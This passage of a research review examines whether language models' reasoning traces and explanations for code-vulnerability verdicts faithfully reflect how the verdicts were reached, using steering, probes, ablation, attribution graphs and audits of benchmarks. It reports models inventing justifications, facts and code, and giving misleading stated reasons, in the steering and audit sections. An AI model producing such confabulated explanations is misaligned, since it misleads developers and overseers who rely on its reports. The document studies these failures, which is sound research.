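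Two other models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then compared the steered traces with the originals. When steering induced a tool call, the trace often contained a made-up justification. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the two judges agreed on how to classify 58 of these cases, and 53 of those traces contained invented facts, default values or user wishes. In one, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. The unsteered model explained that it couldn't play music. The steered model reasoned that the user might want the song, that the tool was for setting the volume, and that the correct action was therefore to set the volume to 100.

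Invention was much rarer when steering prevented a call. There, the models more often hesitated at length or wavered between the two choices.

The experiment shows that a trace can rationalise a choice imposed by steering the model internally, but not how often this happens without steering. The researchers also steered the model throughout the response, not just before the reasoning began, so the steering may have acted directly on the final choice. Reasoning made Qwen3-4B easier to steer. Steering induced a tool call in 62% of the When2Call cases with reasoning switched on and 29% with it switched off. The difference should have been smaller if the trace only justified a choice already made, but a longer response also gives the steering more tokens to act on.

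*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) found almost the opposite in a similar task. The model, Qwen3-8B, read part of a group conversation and had to decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning began, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 of a classifier given only the conversation text. The probe's AUROC was still between 0.64 and 0.68 at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the trace, but reached 0.976 at the end.

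By contrast, probes became less accurate over the course of the trace at identifying which of five kinds of contribution the conversation called for, such as correcting a factual error. Their accuracy fell from about 51% before the trace to 34% by the end, close to the 29% that probes reached on shuffled labels. Mendi and Bent suggest that the model first recognises the situation and then uses its reasoning to decide what to do about it.

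When the same model was trained to give the decision without reasoning, a probe could predict that decision almost perfectly before any output, with an AUROC of 0.997. Whether a model commits to a decision early therefore depends on how developers train and run it, so a security team would have to measure this on its own system.

The late rise in the reasoning model has some weaknesses as evidence. It was measured in only 196 cases, at four points in the trace. By the last point, the model has usually written out its reasons, so the probe may only be detecting that text. On full conversations, rather than the three-line versions in the main test, the probes also detected a modest signal before the reasoning began.

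Mendi and Bent also found that Qwen3-8B chose to speak nearly every time without its reasoning, and that cutting the trace short to force an answer shifted its decisions towards speaking. Replacing the missing reasoning with neutral filler changed even more decisions. A forced answer can therefore reflect the interruption rather than what the model would have answered at that point.

### Why early commitment isn't confabulation

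*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls steps "confabulated" if a model writes them after its answer has settled. The paper uses the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to activations from earlier layers, to measure how much probability each step gave to the correct answer. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the internal signal and the written answer agreed on timing at 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches that the paper's detectors flagged, 58.0% were "confabulated".

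They say that the label only describes when the model reaches its verdict. A model can reach a verdict early and still give its real reasons for it. For example, it might work out while reading `ResizeOutputTensors` that nothing rules out a zero, then spend a page explaining that. A probe would find the verdict at the first token of the trace, but the explanation would still be faithful.

Later steps can also matter without changing the verdict in a particular run. Suppose a model leans towards "vulnerable" and then examines the callers. If none of them rejects zero, the check confirms the verdict, and an answer forced before the check will match the one after it. The check could have changed the verdict only if a caller had contained a guard. Testing whether it would have requires running the same model on a version of the program with such a guard.

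Li, Yang and colleagues track the probability of the correct answer, so a model that settles early on a wrong answer looks as if it never settled. The attention probes in *Reasoning Theater* avoid this problem because they predict whichever answer the model ends up giving.

Timing is more useful for finding unfinished judgements, especially in agents that fetch evidence as they go. If the whole program is in the prompt, the model has processed the callers before it writes anything, so an early verdict may take them into account. But if an agent has to open each file with a tool, its activations can't contain a file's contents before it opens the file. A reviewer could measure the probable verdict before and after the agent reads each file. If the verdict never changed, even when a file contained a guard that should have changed it, that would be good evidence that the agent wasn't using what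 it found.

### Probes and ablation on 200 security tasks

Few researchers have looked inside a reasoning model while it analyses code. Li and colleagues, who distinguished faithfulness from monitorability, did so with a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The model analysed 200 pieces of code for flaws such as injection, memory errors and use of memory after it has been freed. The researchers then fed each prompt and response back into the model and averaged the activations over up to 256 tokens of the response.

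They trained probes to tell whether the response identified a vulnerability, traced the flow of data, or assessed whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. The labels came from simple rules based on wording, so a response counted as tracing the flow of data even if it did so incorrectly. The probes reached AUCs (the same measure as AUROC) between 0.84 and 0.98.

These high scores don't show that the stated analysis produced the verdict. Classifiers given only which words occurred in the same text did about as well, and none of the differences was statistically clear. The probes' advantage over these classifiers was also no greater for the model's own analyses than for analyses written by a larger DeepSeek model. After a network reads the words "buffer overflow", its activations will reflect them, whoever wrote them. In 170 of the 200 cases, the researchers also used the text that follows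 the reasoning trace, so the probes mostly measured the model's activations as it reread its final explanation.

An ablation gave more direct evidence. The probe for identifying a vulnerability defines a direction in the activations. Li and colleagues replaced the activations' component along that direction with its average value and had the model analyse 59 pieces of code again. They did the same with five random directions for comparison.

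The ablation changed the verdict in 15 of the 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for each random direction (p = 0.051). The original response had identified a vulnerability in 27 cases, and the ablation removed that statement from 13 of them (p = 0.034). Two runs without any intervention gave identical text, so the changes came from the interventions.

This is weak evidence that the direction affects what the model concludes, because the p-value for verdicts narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05 and the researchers didn't correct for running several tests. Random directions also changed a good number of verdicts, which suggests that many verdicts were easy to change. The researchers could extract a verdict from both outputs in only 36 of the 59 cases. The verdict changed in 15 of those 36 cases (42%), and it is unknown how many of the other 23 changed.

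Even a stronger result would leave the main question open. "This code has a vulnerability" is practically the verdict itself, so it isn't surprising that suppressing it changes the verdict. To test the stated reasons, researchers would need to suppress a finding that the verdict is supposedly based on, such as that a value from the file reaches the division, and leave everything else intact. Li and colleagues say their tests don't establish this kind of selective control, and describe the result as causal evidence relevant to faithfulness rather than full validation.

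### Seven attempts to locate the effect of a hint

In a second study, on general exam questions, Li and colleagues looked for the place in the same model where a misleading hint takes effect. Like Young, they used the hint about a Stanford professor. The model gave the hinted answer to 112 of 398 questions, 48 of which it had answered correctly without the hint. One question asked what Pope Urban II's remarks about Jerusalem illustrated. Without the hint, the model correctly chose pilgrimages, but it switched to the reconstruction of trade routes when told that the professor favoured that answer.

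The researchers used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. They ran the model without the hint, copied activations from selected places into the run with the hint, and measured how far the preference for the correct answer returned:

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{hinted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{hinted}}}$$

Here $m$ is the model's score for the correct option minus its score for the hinted one. If $m$ is 4 without the hint, −2 with it and 1 after patching, then $R$ is 0.5, meaning the patch undid half of the hint's effect. If one place carried the hint's influence, patching it should restore much more in cases where the hint changed the answer than in similar cases where it didn't.

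None of the seven tests established such a place. The tests included controls for the position of the hinted option, patches after the reasoning had ended, and different ways of choosing layers. A scan of six layers and the last 24 token positions found promising places, but their apparent advantage disappeared both when the researchers patched them together and when they used held-out cases.

The hint's influence may be spread widely through the network, or the methods may have been too crude to find it. The measure also has limitations, since Li and colleagues cut off values of $R$ below 0 and above 1, and the denominator varied between the two groups. In the cases they selected for closer study, 73% of the traces mentioned the professor, but they couldn't establish whether what the traces said about the hint matched how it had worked inside the model.

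The hint's effect was easier to detect from outside the model. Another model with access to the correct answers identified all 22 test cases correctly, but so did a rule based only on whether the final answer matched the hint.

### Circuits behind a verdict

Researchers can also try to map the whole route from input to output, rather than test a place chosen in advance. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this with attribution graphs. They replaced parts of the network with components that are easier to interpret, then traced how strongly each one influenced later components and the output. Unlike ordinary attribution scores, which credit only the input, these graphs also credit the steps in between. Because the graphs describe the modified network, researchers have to confirm the important links by intervening in the original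 model.

Esakkiraja and colleagues note Lindsey and colleagues' finding that Claude chose rhyming words before it had finished the line of poetry leading up to them. In another example, the model described adding two numbers by the schoolbook method. That method is a correct way to add, but the graph showed that the model had computed the sum differently, so its description was unfaithful.

Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026), in *Dissecting the Black Box*, applied a tool for making such graphs to a security task. They gave Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google, 236 vulnerable and 236 safe functions in C and C++. They also compared the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the network draws on at each step. Each head $h$ received a score:

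$$I_h = (\bar{m}_{\text{vuln}} - \bar{m}_{\text{safe}}) + 0.5\,(\bar{H}_{\text{safe}} - \bar{H}_{\text{vuln}})$$

The averages cover only correctly classified functions. $\bar{m}$ is the average of the head's strongest attention to any one token, and $\bar{H}$ measures how widely its attention is spread. A negative score means the head focuses more sharply on safe code.

The five largest head scores by magnitude were all negative. Al Atiiq and colleagues conclude that the model mainly looks for signs of safety, such as bounds checks, and calls a function vulnerable if these "safety detectors" don't activate. If they are right, the model can answer "vulnerable" without finding a flaw. An explanation that gave the flaw as its reason would then be confabulated, even if the flaw was real. The model could also raise false alarms on safe code written in an unfamiliar style.

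They then disabled parts of the network and tested it on functions that it had originally classified correctly.

| Disabled part | Vulnerable functions still correct | Safe functions still correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Layer 6 | 27.7% | 94.6% |
| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| One attention head in layer 0 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

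These parts clearly affect the verdict, but the results fit poorly with the proposed explanation. If the model answers "vulnerable" when its safety detectors are inactive, disabling one should make it label safe code as vulnerable. The attention head in the last row is one of the five supposed safety detectors. With it disabled, the model still classified 95.1% of the safe functions correctly but misclassified more than a third of the vulnerable ones. Disabling layer 10 had a similar but larger effect. The model seems instead to answer "safe" unless something actively signals a flaw. Al Atiiq and colleagues draw the same conclusion about layer 11, although elsewhere they describe "vulnerable" as the default.

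The percentages in the table match a test set of 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions. If those were all the functions the model classified correctly, it recognised 94% of the safe functions but only 35% of the vulnerable ones, which would also suggest that it defaults to "safe". Because the test left out the model's mistakes, it can't show whether a wrong verdict arises in the same way as a right one.

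The results for the middle layers also conflict. The count of active units was three to five times as high for vulnerable functions as for safe ones in layers 6 to 15, but the overall size of the activations was generally indistinguishable between the two groups in layers 4 to 23. These measures capture different things, so both results could be correct, but they don't support a single account of where the model detects flaws. The counts are so high that they probably add up many tokens, in which case longer functions would produce higher counts. Length could also affect the attention heads' scores, since attention tends to spread out over a longer text. If the vulnerable functions were longer on average, some of the "safety detectors" might be responding to length.

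Gemma-2-2b is also far smaller than the models companies use for security work, and here it gave its verdicts without a reasoning trace. The claim that it used only 16% of its capacity comes from the graph of a single function.

The idea of safety detectors is still worth testing because anyone can check one of its predictions without access to the network. Al Atiiq and colleagues suggest that an attacker could make vulnerable code look safe by adding harmless but irrelevant checks. `ResizeOutputTensors` already has a similar check, for an even split. A developer could remove that check, leave the faulty division in place, and see whether a model's verdict on the function changes from safe to vulnerable.

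## Verdicts given without the evidence needed to decide

A judgement is easiest to identify as unfinished when the input lacked the necessary evidence, because we don't have to look inside the model or decide whether its trace reflects how it reached the verdict. Risse and colleagues measured how common this is in three popular datasets of functions, BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. The makers of these datasets collected code changes that fixed vulnerabilities, and labelled the earlier version of every changed function as vulnerable.

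The researchers drew 100 functions with this label at random from each dataset. Two of them independently reviewed all 300, which took more than 150 hours. For each function, they read the code change and any public report of the vulnerability, and allowed themselves 15 minutes to decide whether the function was really the source of a vulnerability. They agreed on 82% of the functions and resolved the rest by discussion. Only 151 of the 300 were vulnerable. Many of the others had changed only to accommodate a fix elsewhere, for instance to pass a buffer's size to a function that now required it.

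They then concluded that none of these 151 vulnerabilities could be identified from the function alone. Across the datasets, 43% to 52% of the vulnerabilities depended on what another function does, and 40% to 47% on the arguments callers pass, as in `ResizeOutputTensors`. The researchers also took 30 functions labelled safe from each dataset and tried to invent a surrounding program that would make each one vulnerable. They succeeded with 82 of the 90. By this standard, 233 of the 241 functions (97%) could not be judged from their own code alone.

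The standard is strict, because almost any function that takes a pointer will crash in some imaginable program. The 82 invented programs therefore don't show that anyone had a serious reason to doubt those functions. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) gives a lower estimate. It had Claude Opus 4.8 judge 138 vulnerable functions, and the model found that 99 of them (71.7%) required evidence from outside the function. The model also received a summary of each confirmed flaw, which may have made some functions look easier to decide than they were. The missing evidence was most often in the code of a function that the target function calls (60%) and only 19% of the time in a caller's checks, so an agent that opens only the callers would often still lack the evidence it needs.

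A model that sees only such a function and answers "vulnerable" or "safe" has made an unfinished judgement, unless it already knows the missing code. This is true however confident the model is, and even if its answer is right. *VULPO* (2025) describes a Linux kernel function that calls `devm_kasprintf` and uses the result without checking it. The result can be a null pointer if memory runs out, but only code further down the call chain shows this. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, consistently judged the function safe when it saw nothing else, but found the flaw once it also had the code of `devm_kasprintf`. A larger model might remember from training how `devm_kasprintf` behaves, but that won't help with a company's private code.

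An explanation that covers only the function can't show that evidence needed for the verdict is missing. Attribution methods score only the code in the input, and a trace that discusses only the visible lines reads the same whether or not the callers are safe. Qwen3-4B could have described every line it saw accurately and still had no basis for answering "safe".

Supplying the missing code doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) found no consistent gain in accuracy from adding code from other functions. In one set of 12 comparisons between amounts of context, only three differences were statistically significant, and all favoured less context. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) likewise reports that simply adding context to the prompt doesn't solve the problem.

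### High scores from word counts

If the functions contain too little information, it is odd that detectors score so well on them. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier that received only the number of times each word occurred in a function, with no information about the order of the words. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. They compared its F1 score with that of the leading detector for each dataset. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of flagged functions that have the label "vulnerable", with recall $R$, the share of functions with that label that the detector flags:

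$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The last column of the table gives the score for calling every function vulnerable, calculated from the share of functions labeled vulnerable in each dataset.

| Dataset and measure | Leading detector | Word counts only | Everything "vulnerable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul, F1 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Devign, F1 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Devign, accuracy | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
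| DiverseVul, F1 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The BigVul result is striking because word counts can't show whether a check comes before or after the operation it protects. The F1 score on Devign is much less impressive than it looks, because a detector that flags everything would score slightly higher. On DiverseVul, the word counts were nearly useless. The researchers acknowledge that they have shown only that a detector could get a high score using such cues, not that the leading detectors rely on them.

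The label errors are stronger evidence against the BigVul scores. A detector can reach an F1 of 0.96 only if it flags at least 92% of the functions labelled vulnerable. But the researchers checked 100 of the functions with that label and found that only 39 were vulnerable. If that sample is typical, most of the functions that the leading detector is credited with flagging correctly contain no vulnerability, so it must have learned something about how the dataset's makers chose their labels.

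### Vulnerable/patched pairs

If a verdict depends on a flaw, it should change when a developer fixes the flaw. A vulnerable/patched pair tests this with two versions of a function that share most of their text. For `ResizeOutputTensors`, the patched version could stop with an error if `num_splits` is zero, before it reaches the even-split check. A detector that reacts to the function's name or general style will tend to give both versions the same verdict. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), Risse and Böhme found in earlier work that leading detectors could not distinguish vulnerable functions from their patched versions.

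*Let the Trial Begin* (2025) follows the PrimeVul benchmark in listing four possible outcomes for a pair. The model can get both versions right, call both vulnerable, call both safe, or reverse them by flagging only the patched version.

If the model says the original version is vulnerable because nothing rules out zero, and still calls the code vulnerable after the patch rules out zero, that reason wasn't necessary for the verdict. The model may still have used it the first time, then found another fault in the patched version, possibly a real one.

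Two verdicts of "safe" are harder to interpret. The model may have missed the flaw, or it may have noticed the division and refused to call it a vulnerability without evidence about the callers. *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 more often withheld a verdict of "vulnerable" when it depended on missing code, while Gemini more readily judged the code it could see. As a result, Gemini detected 12 vulnerable functions that no other model did, but it also raised more false alarms. The more cautious approach still leaves the judgement unfinished, because a model that has to choose between two answers can withhold "vulnerable" only by answering "not vulnerable", for which it also lacks the evidence.

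The two versions also need different evidence. The zero check inside `ResizeOutputTensors` rules out this crash whatever the callers do, so the patched function can be judged on its own, but judging the original requires seeing its callers. Without them, a careful model would answer "can't tell" for the original and "safe from this flaw" for the patched version, and the test gives no credit for "can't tell".

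### Skill and the rate of alarms

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, compared real detectors with a null model that ignores the code. It flags every function with the same probability $p$, independently of any other function. The expected shares of the four outcomes are then

$$\text{both flagged} = p^2, \qquad \text{both cleared} = (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{correct} = \text{reversed} = p(1-p)$$

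A coin toss (the null model at $p = 0.5$) gets 25% of pairs right, a higher share than 65 of the 68 language models that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested, but it also reverses 25%. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the reversed pairs from the correct ones to get a net score, which is zero for the null model at any value of $p$.

They tested seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, on six sets of pairs, and 61 smaller open models on one of those sets. Each model gave three verdicts on every function, and the majority verdict counted. The table shows results for five of the models on the largest set, a sample of 1,000 pairs in C and C++.

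| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7 | 0.667 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 | 0.628 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 | 0.590 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 6.8 | 0.524 |

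GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 score in the table and flagged both versions in 82% of pairs. A detector that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.67 on a set with equal numbers of vulnerable and patched functions. *AEGIS* (2026) points out that such a detector also raises a false alarm on every safe function. Across all 42 combinations of model and benchmark, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs where the model flagged both versions, but only 0.16 with the share of correct pairs.

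For 37 of the 68 models, the net score was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Nearly all the models also gave both versions the same verdict more often than the null model would. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the text common to both versions determines the verdicts, but this is too strong for the better models. When Claude Opus 4.8 gave the two versions different verdicts, both verdicts were correct in 90% of cases, which would be very unlikely if it were not responding to the patch. For Qwen3-8B, the figure was 65%.

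This critique weakens earlier claims based on F1 when about half of the functions in a dataset are vulnerable. On Devign, the leading detector's F1 of 0.68 is barely above the 0.65 it would get by flagging every function. In published results that Cichoń and Dmitruk collected, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.66 on one benchmark but got only 1% of the pairs right. The critique doesn't explain the scores on BigVul, where flagging every function gives an F1 of only 0.09. The word-count result is a better reason to be suspicious of those scores.

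The paper's title is also too broad, because not every function-level score has this fault. The net score is recall minus the false-alarm rate, so on a balanced set of pairs, accuracy is 0.5 plus half the net score. Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy of about 58% therefore gives the same information as its net score of 15.8 points. Accuracy misleads mainly on unbalanced datasets, where a detector can score well by calling everything safe.

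Earlier conclusions that models have almost no skill, based on a low share of correct pairs, also need some correction. A model that flags 88% of functions, as GPT-5.2 did, would by chance get about 10.6% of pairs right and reverse another 10.6%. GPT-5.2 got 11.1% right but reversed only 1.9%, so it does respond to some patches, though its verdict usually stays at "vulnerable". The correction can also change rankings. Qwen3-8B beat Claude Opus 4.8 on four of the six benchmarks by correct pairs, but on only two by net score.

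Cichoń and Dmitruk also trained probes on the activations of 67 open models. In pairs whose versions were nearly equal in length, a typical probe gave the vulnerable version the higher score 78% of the time, compared with 64% for a classifier based on word frequencies. Across all pairs, the written verdicts of six of these models separated the versions only 50% to 57% of the time. But the probes did little better than chance when a patch removed code, so they probably detect the kind of code that patches add. The researchers didn't test whether the models use this information. The result doesn't contradict Risse and colleagues, since a probe can identify which version looks patched without any evidence that the other is vulnerable.

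The choice of pairs limits what the results show about the models' skill. Nobody selected the pairs to be decidable from the function alone or measured how well people do on them, so some of the identical verdicts may be due to missing context rather than poor analysis. All the models also received the same prompt, and different wording might have changed how often they output "vulnerable".

### Letting the model abstain

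Risse and colleagues suggest giving detectors a third option, to abstain. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives the standard definitions. A classifier $f$ produces a verdict for input $x$, and a selector $g$ decides whether to release it ($g(x) = 1$) or abstain ($g(x) = 0$). Two numbers describe the result:

$$\text{coverage} = P(g(x)=1), \qquad \text{selective risk} = E[\ell(f(x),y) \mid g(x)=1]$$

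Here $y$ is the right answer and $\ell$ is the loss, for example 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. If a detector gives verdicts on 40 of 100 functions and 4 of those verdicts are wrong, its coverage is 40% and its selective risk is 10%. Developers usually make the selector abstain when the model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold can reduce the risk, but leaves more functions without a verdict.

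However, a detector's uncertainty is a poor indicator of missing evidence. A detector that has learned which words go with which label can give a high-confidence verdict on a function without having its callers as input. On a dataset like BigVul, it could have high coverage and low measured risk even if every verdict was unfinished. If it abstained whenever the function alone was insufficient to decide, it would almost never answer, as Risse and colleagues acknowledge.

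A more useful approach is to ask the model what is missing. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) describes a prompt that asks a model whether the context is sufficient to reach a verdict and, if not, which functions it needs. The researchers used this prompt, along with manual checks, to screen examples for a dataset. In a working detector, an agent could use the list of functions to choose which files to open next, and a reviewer could compare the list with the files the agent opened. For `ResizeOutputTensors`, a good answer would name the callers and the code that reads `num_splits` from the neural-network file. The weakness is that a model may wrongly say the context is sufficient and then have no reason to look further.

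### Findings that state their conditions

A detector doesn't have to abstain if it can say under what conditions a function would be vulnerable. Risse and colleagues proposed this as another alternative to a yes-or-no verdict, and Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, built a method around it called CREED. A single prompt takes a language model through five steps:

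1. Identify the actions in the code, from small operations such as using a pointer to the purpose of the whole function.
2. For each action, infer the developer's beliefs, meaning the facts that the developer assumed to be true.
3. Judge whether each belief is reasonable by the standards of good security practice.
4. Work out the conditions under which the belief would be false, even if it is reasonable.
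5. Report the possible vulnerabilities, each with its root cause and the conditions for exploiting it.

One of Liu and Böhme's examples is a login function that returns the same error for an unknown user as for a wrong password, so that attackers can't find out who has an account. The table shows the first four steps for that function, and the same steps applied by hand to `ResizeOutputTensors`.

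| Step | Login function | `ResizeOutputTensors` |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Returns the same error in both cases | Checks for an even split, then divides by `num_splits` |
| Belief | An attacker can't tell the two cases apart | `num_splits` is never zero |
| Reasonable? | Yes, this is standard practice | Yes, if earlier code validates the value |
| Condition that breaks it | The response takes longer for real users, because only then does the function hash the password | A caller passes zero, and the even-split check itself crashes |

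In the report on `ResizeOutputTensors`, the verdict would then be that the program crashes if any caller can pass zero. This is true whatever the callers do, whereas a plain verdict of "vulnerable" would be wrong if they all rejected zero. The developer would also know to check the callers next. According to NVD's entry, a zero can get through.

Liu and Böhme tested CREED on 50 functions with vulnerabilities that became public between September 2025 and March 2026, after the training cutoff of the model they used, Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 counted a finding as a match if it explained the known vulnerability, and the researchers checked every match. CREED explained 39 of the 50 vulnerabilities. The same model explained 34 when used in thinking mode with an ordinary security prompt. For 33 of the 50 functions, CREED produced the matching finding for the vulnerable version and not for the patched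 one.

Someone has to check all these conditions, and CREED produced 310 findings, or 7.9 for every known vulnerability it explained, compared with 11.3 for the thinking mode. Liu and Böhme also passed CREED's findings to the agents from *Let the Trial Begin*, which debate and filter each report. This reduced the ratio to 2.8, but only 18 of the 50 vulnerabilities remained.

The researchers checked the first finding for each function by hand and judged 37 of the 50 to be real vulnerabilities, 14 of them different from the one they were looking for. In ten of the other 13 cases, CREED had stated the conditions correctly, but a caller or another function prevented them from occurring. In the remaining three, it had missed a protection inside the function itself. So 47 of the 50 findings correctly described what would happen under certain conditions, but only 37 were correct verdicts on the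 program. A developer can dismiss the other ten as false alarms only by reading code that CREED never saw.

Removing any step that Liu and Böhme tested made the results worse. Without the instruction to identify actions first, for example, CREED explained only 30 vulnerabilities. This shows that asking for the steps helps, but not that the beliefs the model writes down led to its findings. A developer can still use an unfaithful report, because the condition it states refers to code that the developer can check.

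A report can also leave out the condition that matters. For one function meant to block dangerous text substitutions, CREED listed many ways to get past the filter but missed the one that worked. Judging another function required knowing the application's rule that users who may not download a file may not share it either, but the code didn't contain that rule. Readers can't tell from a list of conditions that one is missing.

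## Audits of stated reasons against the code

Liu and Böhme checked CREED's findings by hand, comparing each stated condition with the code. Other researchers have checked models' ordinary explanations for their verdicts in the same way, in larger numbers and often with a second model as the grader. The auditor sees only the explanation and the code, so such an audit can measure whether the reasons are grounded but not whether they are faithful.

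In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced SecLLMHolmes, a test framework that was the forerunner of these audits. They prepared 228 pieces of code, wrote a reference explanation for each, and tested eight models of the time, including GPT-4. A model's reason counted as correct if it matched the reference on at least two of three measures: shared word sequences, embedding similarity, and GPT-4's assessment.

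One of the functions given to the models replaces special characters in a user's text. Its buffer has room for four characters for each one in the input, but an ampersand becomes five, so a long row of ampersands overflows it. Google's codechat-bison correctly answered that the function could write outside the buffer, but its stated reason, that nothing checks the input's length, was false. On a different program, another Google model, chat-bison, gave a correct reason but the wrong verdict. Its response said that a filter blocked semicolons but let through other characters that an attacker could use to run commands, and then called the code safe.

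Ullah and colleagues use "faithful reasoning" to mean the right reason for the right answer, which is a matter of groundedness.

### The right verdict with the wrong cause

In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often models reach the correct verdict but give the wrong root cause. They tested ten models, from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to Grok 4, on 114 known vulnerabilities, using the vulnerable and patched versions of each. Every model judged each of the 228 samples twice, once with a basic prompt and once with a prompt that named the type of flaw to look for. Each time, the model gave a verdict and a root cause, and GPT-5 compared the cause with a reference. The input also included called functions, callers up to three levels away, type definitions and global variables, so the models had much more of the evidence than in tests on isolated functions.

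Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with a cause that didn't match the reference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not one of the ten models, made the same kind of error on a function whose `strncpy` call read past the end of some data. It correctly called the function vulnerable, but blamed a later call to `sprintf` and described the faulty `strncpy` as "good practice". A developer who followed this advice would probably fix `sprintf` and leave the flaw in place.

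The 30.3% mismatch rate probably understates the problem for "vulnerable" verdicts. Ten models judged 114 vulnerable samples under two prompts, which gives 2,280 verdicts on vulnerable code. At least 114 of the 2,394 correct verdicts, and probably many more, were therefore "safe" verdicts on patched code. The scoring rules leave the reasons for correct "safe" verdicts ungraded, although Lu and colleagues write elsewhere that GPT-5 graded all 4,560 outputs. If those reasons went ungraded, all 725 mismatches belong to correct "vulnerable" verdicts. The mismatch rate among these would be 32% if the models had flagged every vulnerable sample, and 48% if they had flagged two thirds.

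The models were also right in only 52.5% of all cases, barely better than a coin toss, so many of the correct verdicts were probably lucky guesses, which seldom come with a sound explanation. With the basic prompt, Llama 3.1 8B flagged over 80% of the vulnerable samples but gave the right cause for fewer than 10%. This is another form of the flag-rate problem that Cichoń and Dmitruk described. Telling the models the type of flaw reduced the share of wrong causes among correct verdicts from 34.6% to 26.1%, but it also revealed part of the answer.

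In this audit, GPT-5 wrote the reference causes from vulnerability reports, code changes and developers' discussions, then graded the other models' answers against them. If it misunderstood a flaw, both the reference cause and the grades could be wrong. Lu and colleagues limited this risk by testing only on 114 vulnerabilities whose causes people had verified. For 100 of them, two researchers worked out the cause without seeing GPT-5's version and agreed with it every time. People settled the other 14 after GPT-5 had marked the evidence as unresolved. The researchers also reviewed 400 of GPT-5's grades and disagreed with 9% of its mismatches and 1.5% of its matches. If those rates apply to the correct verdicts, the share with mismatched causes falls from 30.3% to about 29%.

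GPT-5 checked whether the model had named the known cause, so a mismatch can also mean that the model found a different, real flaw. Liu and Böhme's review of CREED's findings showed that a function can have more than one. Claude's criticism of `sprintf` could be an example, because writing without a length check may be a real weakness, but its praise of `strncpy` is plainly wrong.

Every model gave acceptable reasoning for both the vulnerable and the patched version in fewer than 30% of pairs. This doesn't support Lu and colleagues' conclusion that models fail to understand the patch more than 70% of the time after correctly identifying the flaw, because the figure is a share of all pairs, including those where the model never identified the flaw. If a model explained the flaw in 40% of pairs and got both versions right in 28%, it would have handled the patch correctly in 70% of the pairs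 where it had found the flaw.

*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* reports much better explanations, based on hand grading of 1,004 explanations from four models on 251 functions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly identified and explained the flaw in 93.6% of cases, while the two GPT models got zero marks about five times as often as Haiku. Full marks for correctness required the right flaw type, location and root cause, so a habit of answering "vulnerable" can't account for Haiku's result.

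But all 251 functions were vulnerable, so the study doesn't show whether Haiku would have described the same flaw in the patched version, where the description would be false. The models could also write freely, so one explanation might mention several possible flaws, whereas Lu and colleagues asked for a root cause in a separate field.

### Overlooked evidence and invented code

To find out how explanations fail, Lu and colleagues read 400 of them and sorted the errors into twelve types, which form four groups.

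| Group | Types of error |
|---|---|
| Focus | Analysing code that has nothing to do with the flaw |
| Code comprehension | Misreading the flow of data, the order of execution, the logic inside a function, or the interaction between functions |
| Logic | Ignoring counter-evidence, mistaking a surface feature for the cause, starting from a false premise, contradicting oneself |
| Generation | Inventing code, constructing far-fetched attacks, adding irrelevant or repetitive text |

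Errors of comprehension and logic were the most common for every model. One of the most frequent was what Lu and colleagues call the "fallacy of incomplete evidence", in which the model cites facts that support its verdict and leaves out an existing check, or other context, that would refute it. GPT-5, which classified the errors in the full set of outputs, applied this label 109 times among DeepSeek-V3's 456 outputs. Errors in the generation group were less common and often rarer in more advanced models, and Grok 4 had 21 cases of invented code.

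Ignoring counter-evidence is the closest of the twelve types to an unfinished judgement. If an explanation never mentions a guard that is in the code, the model may have reached its verdict without considering the guard, or it may have used the guard and left it out of the explanation. Invented code is easier to classify because a verdict that cites it is confabulated by definition. In this audit, models seem to have overlooked relevant code more often than they invented code.

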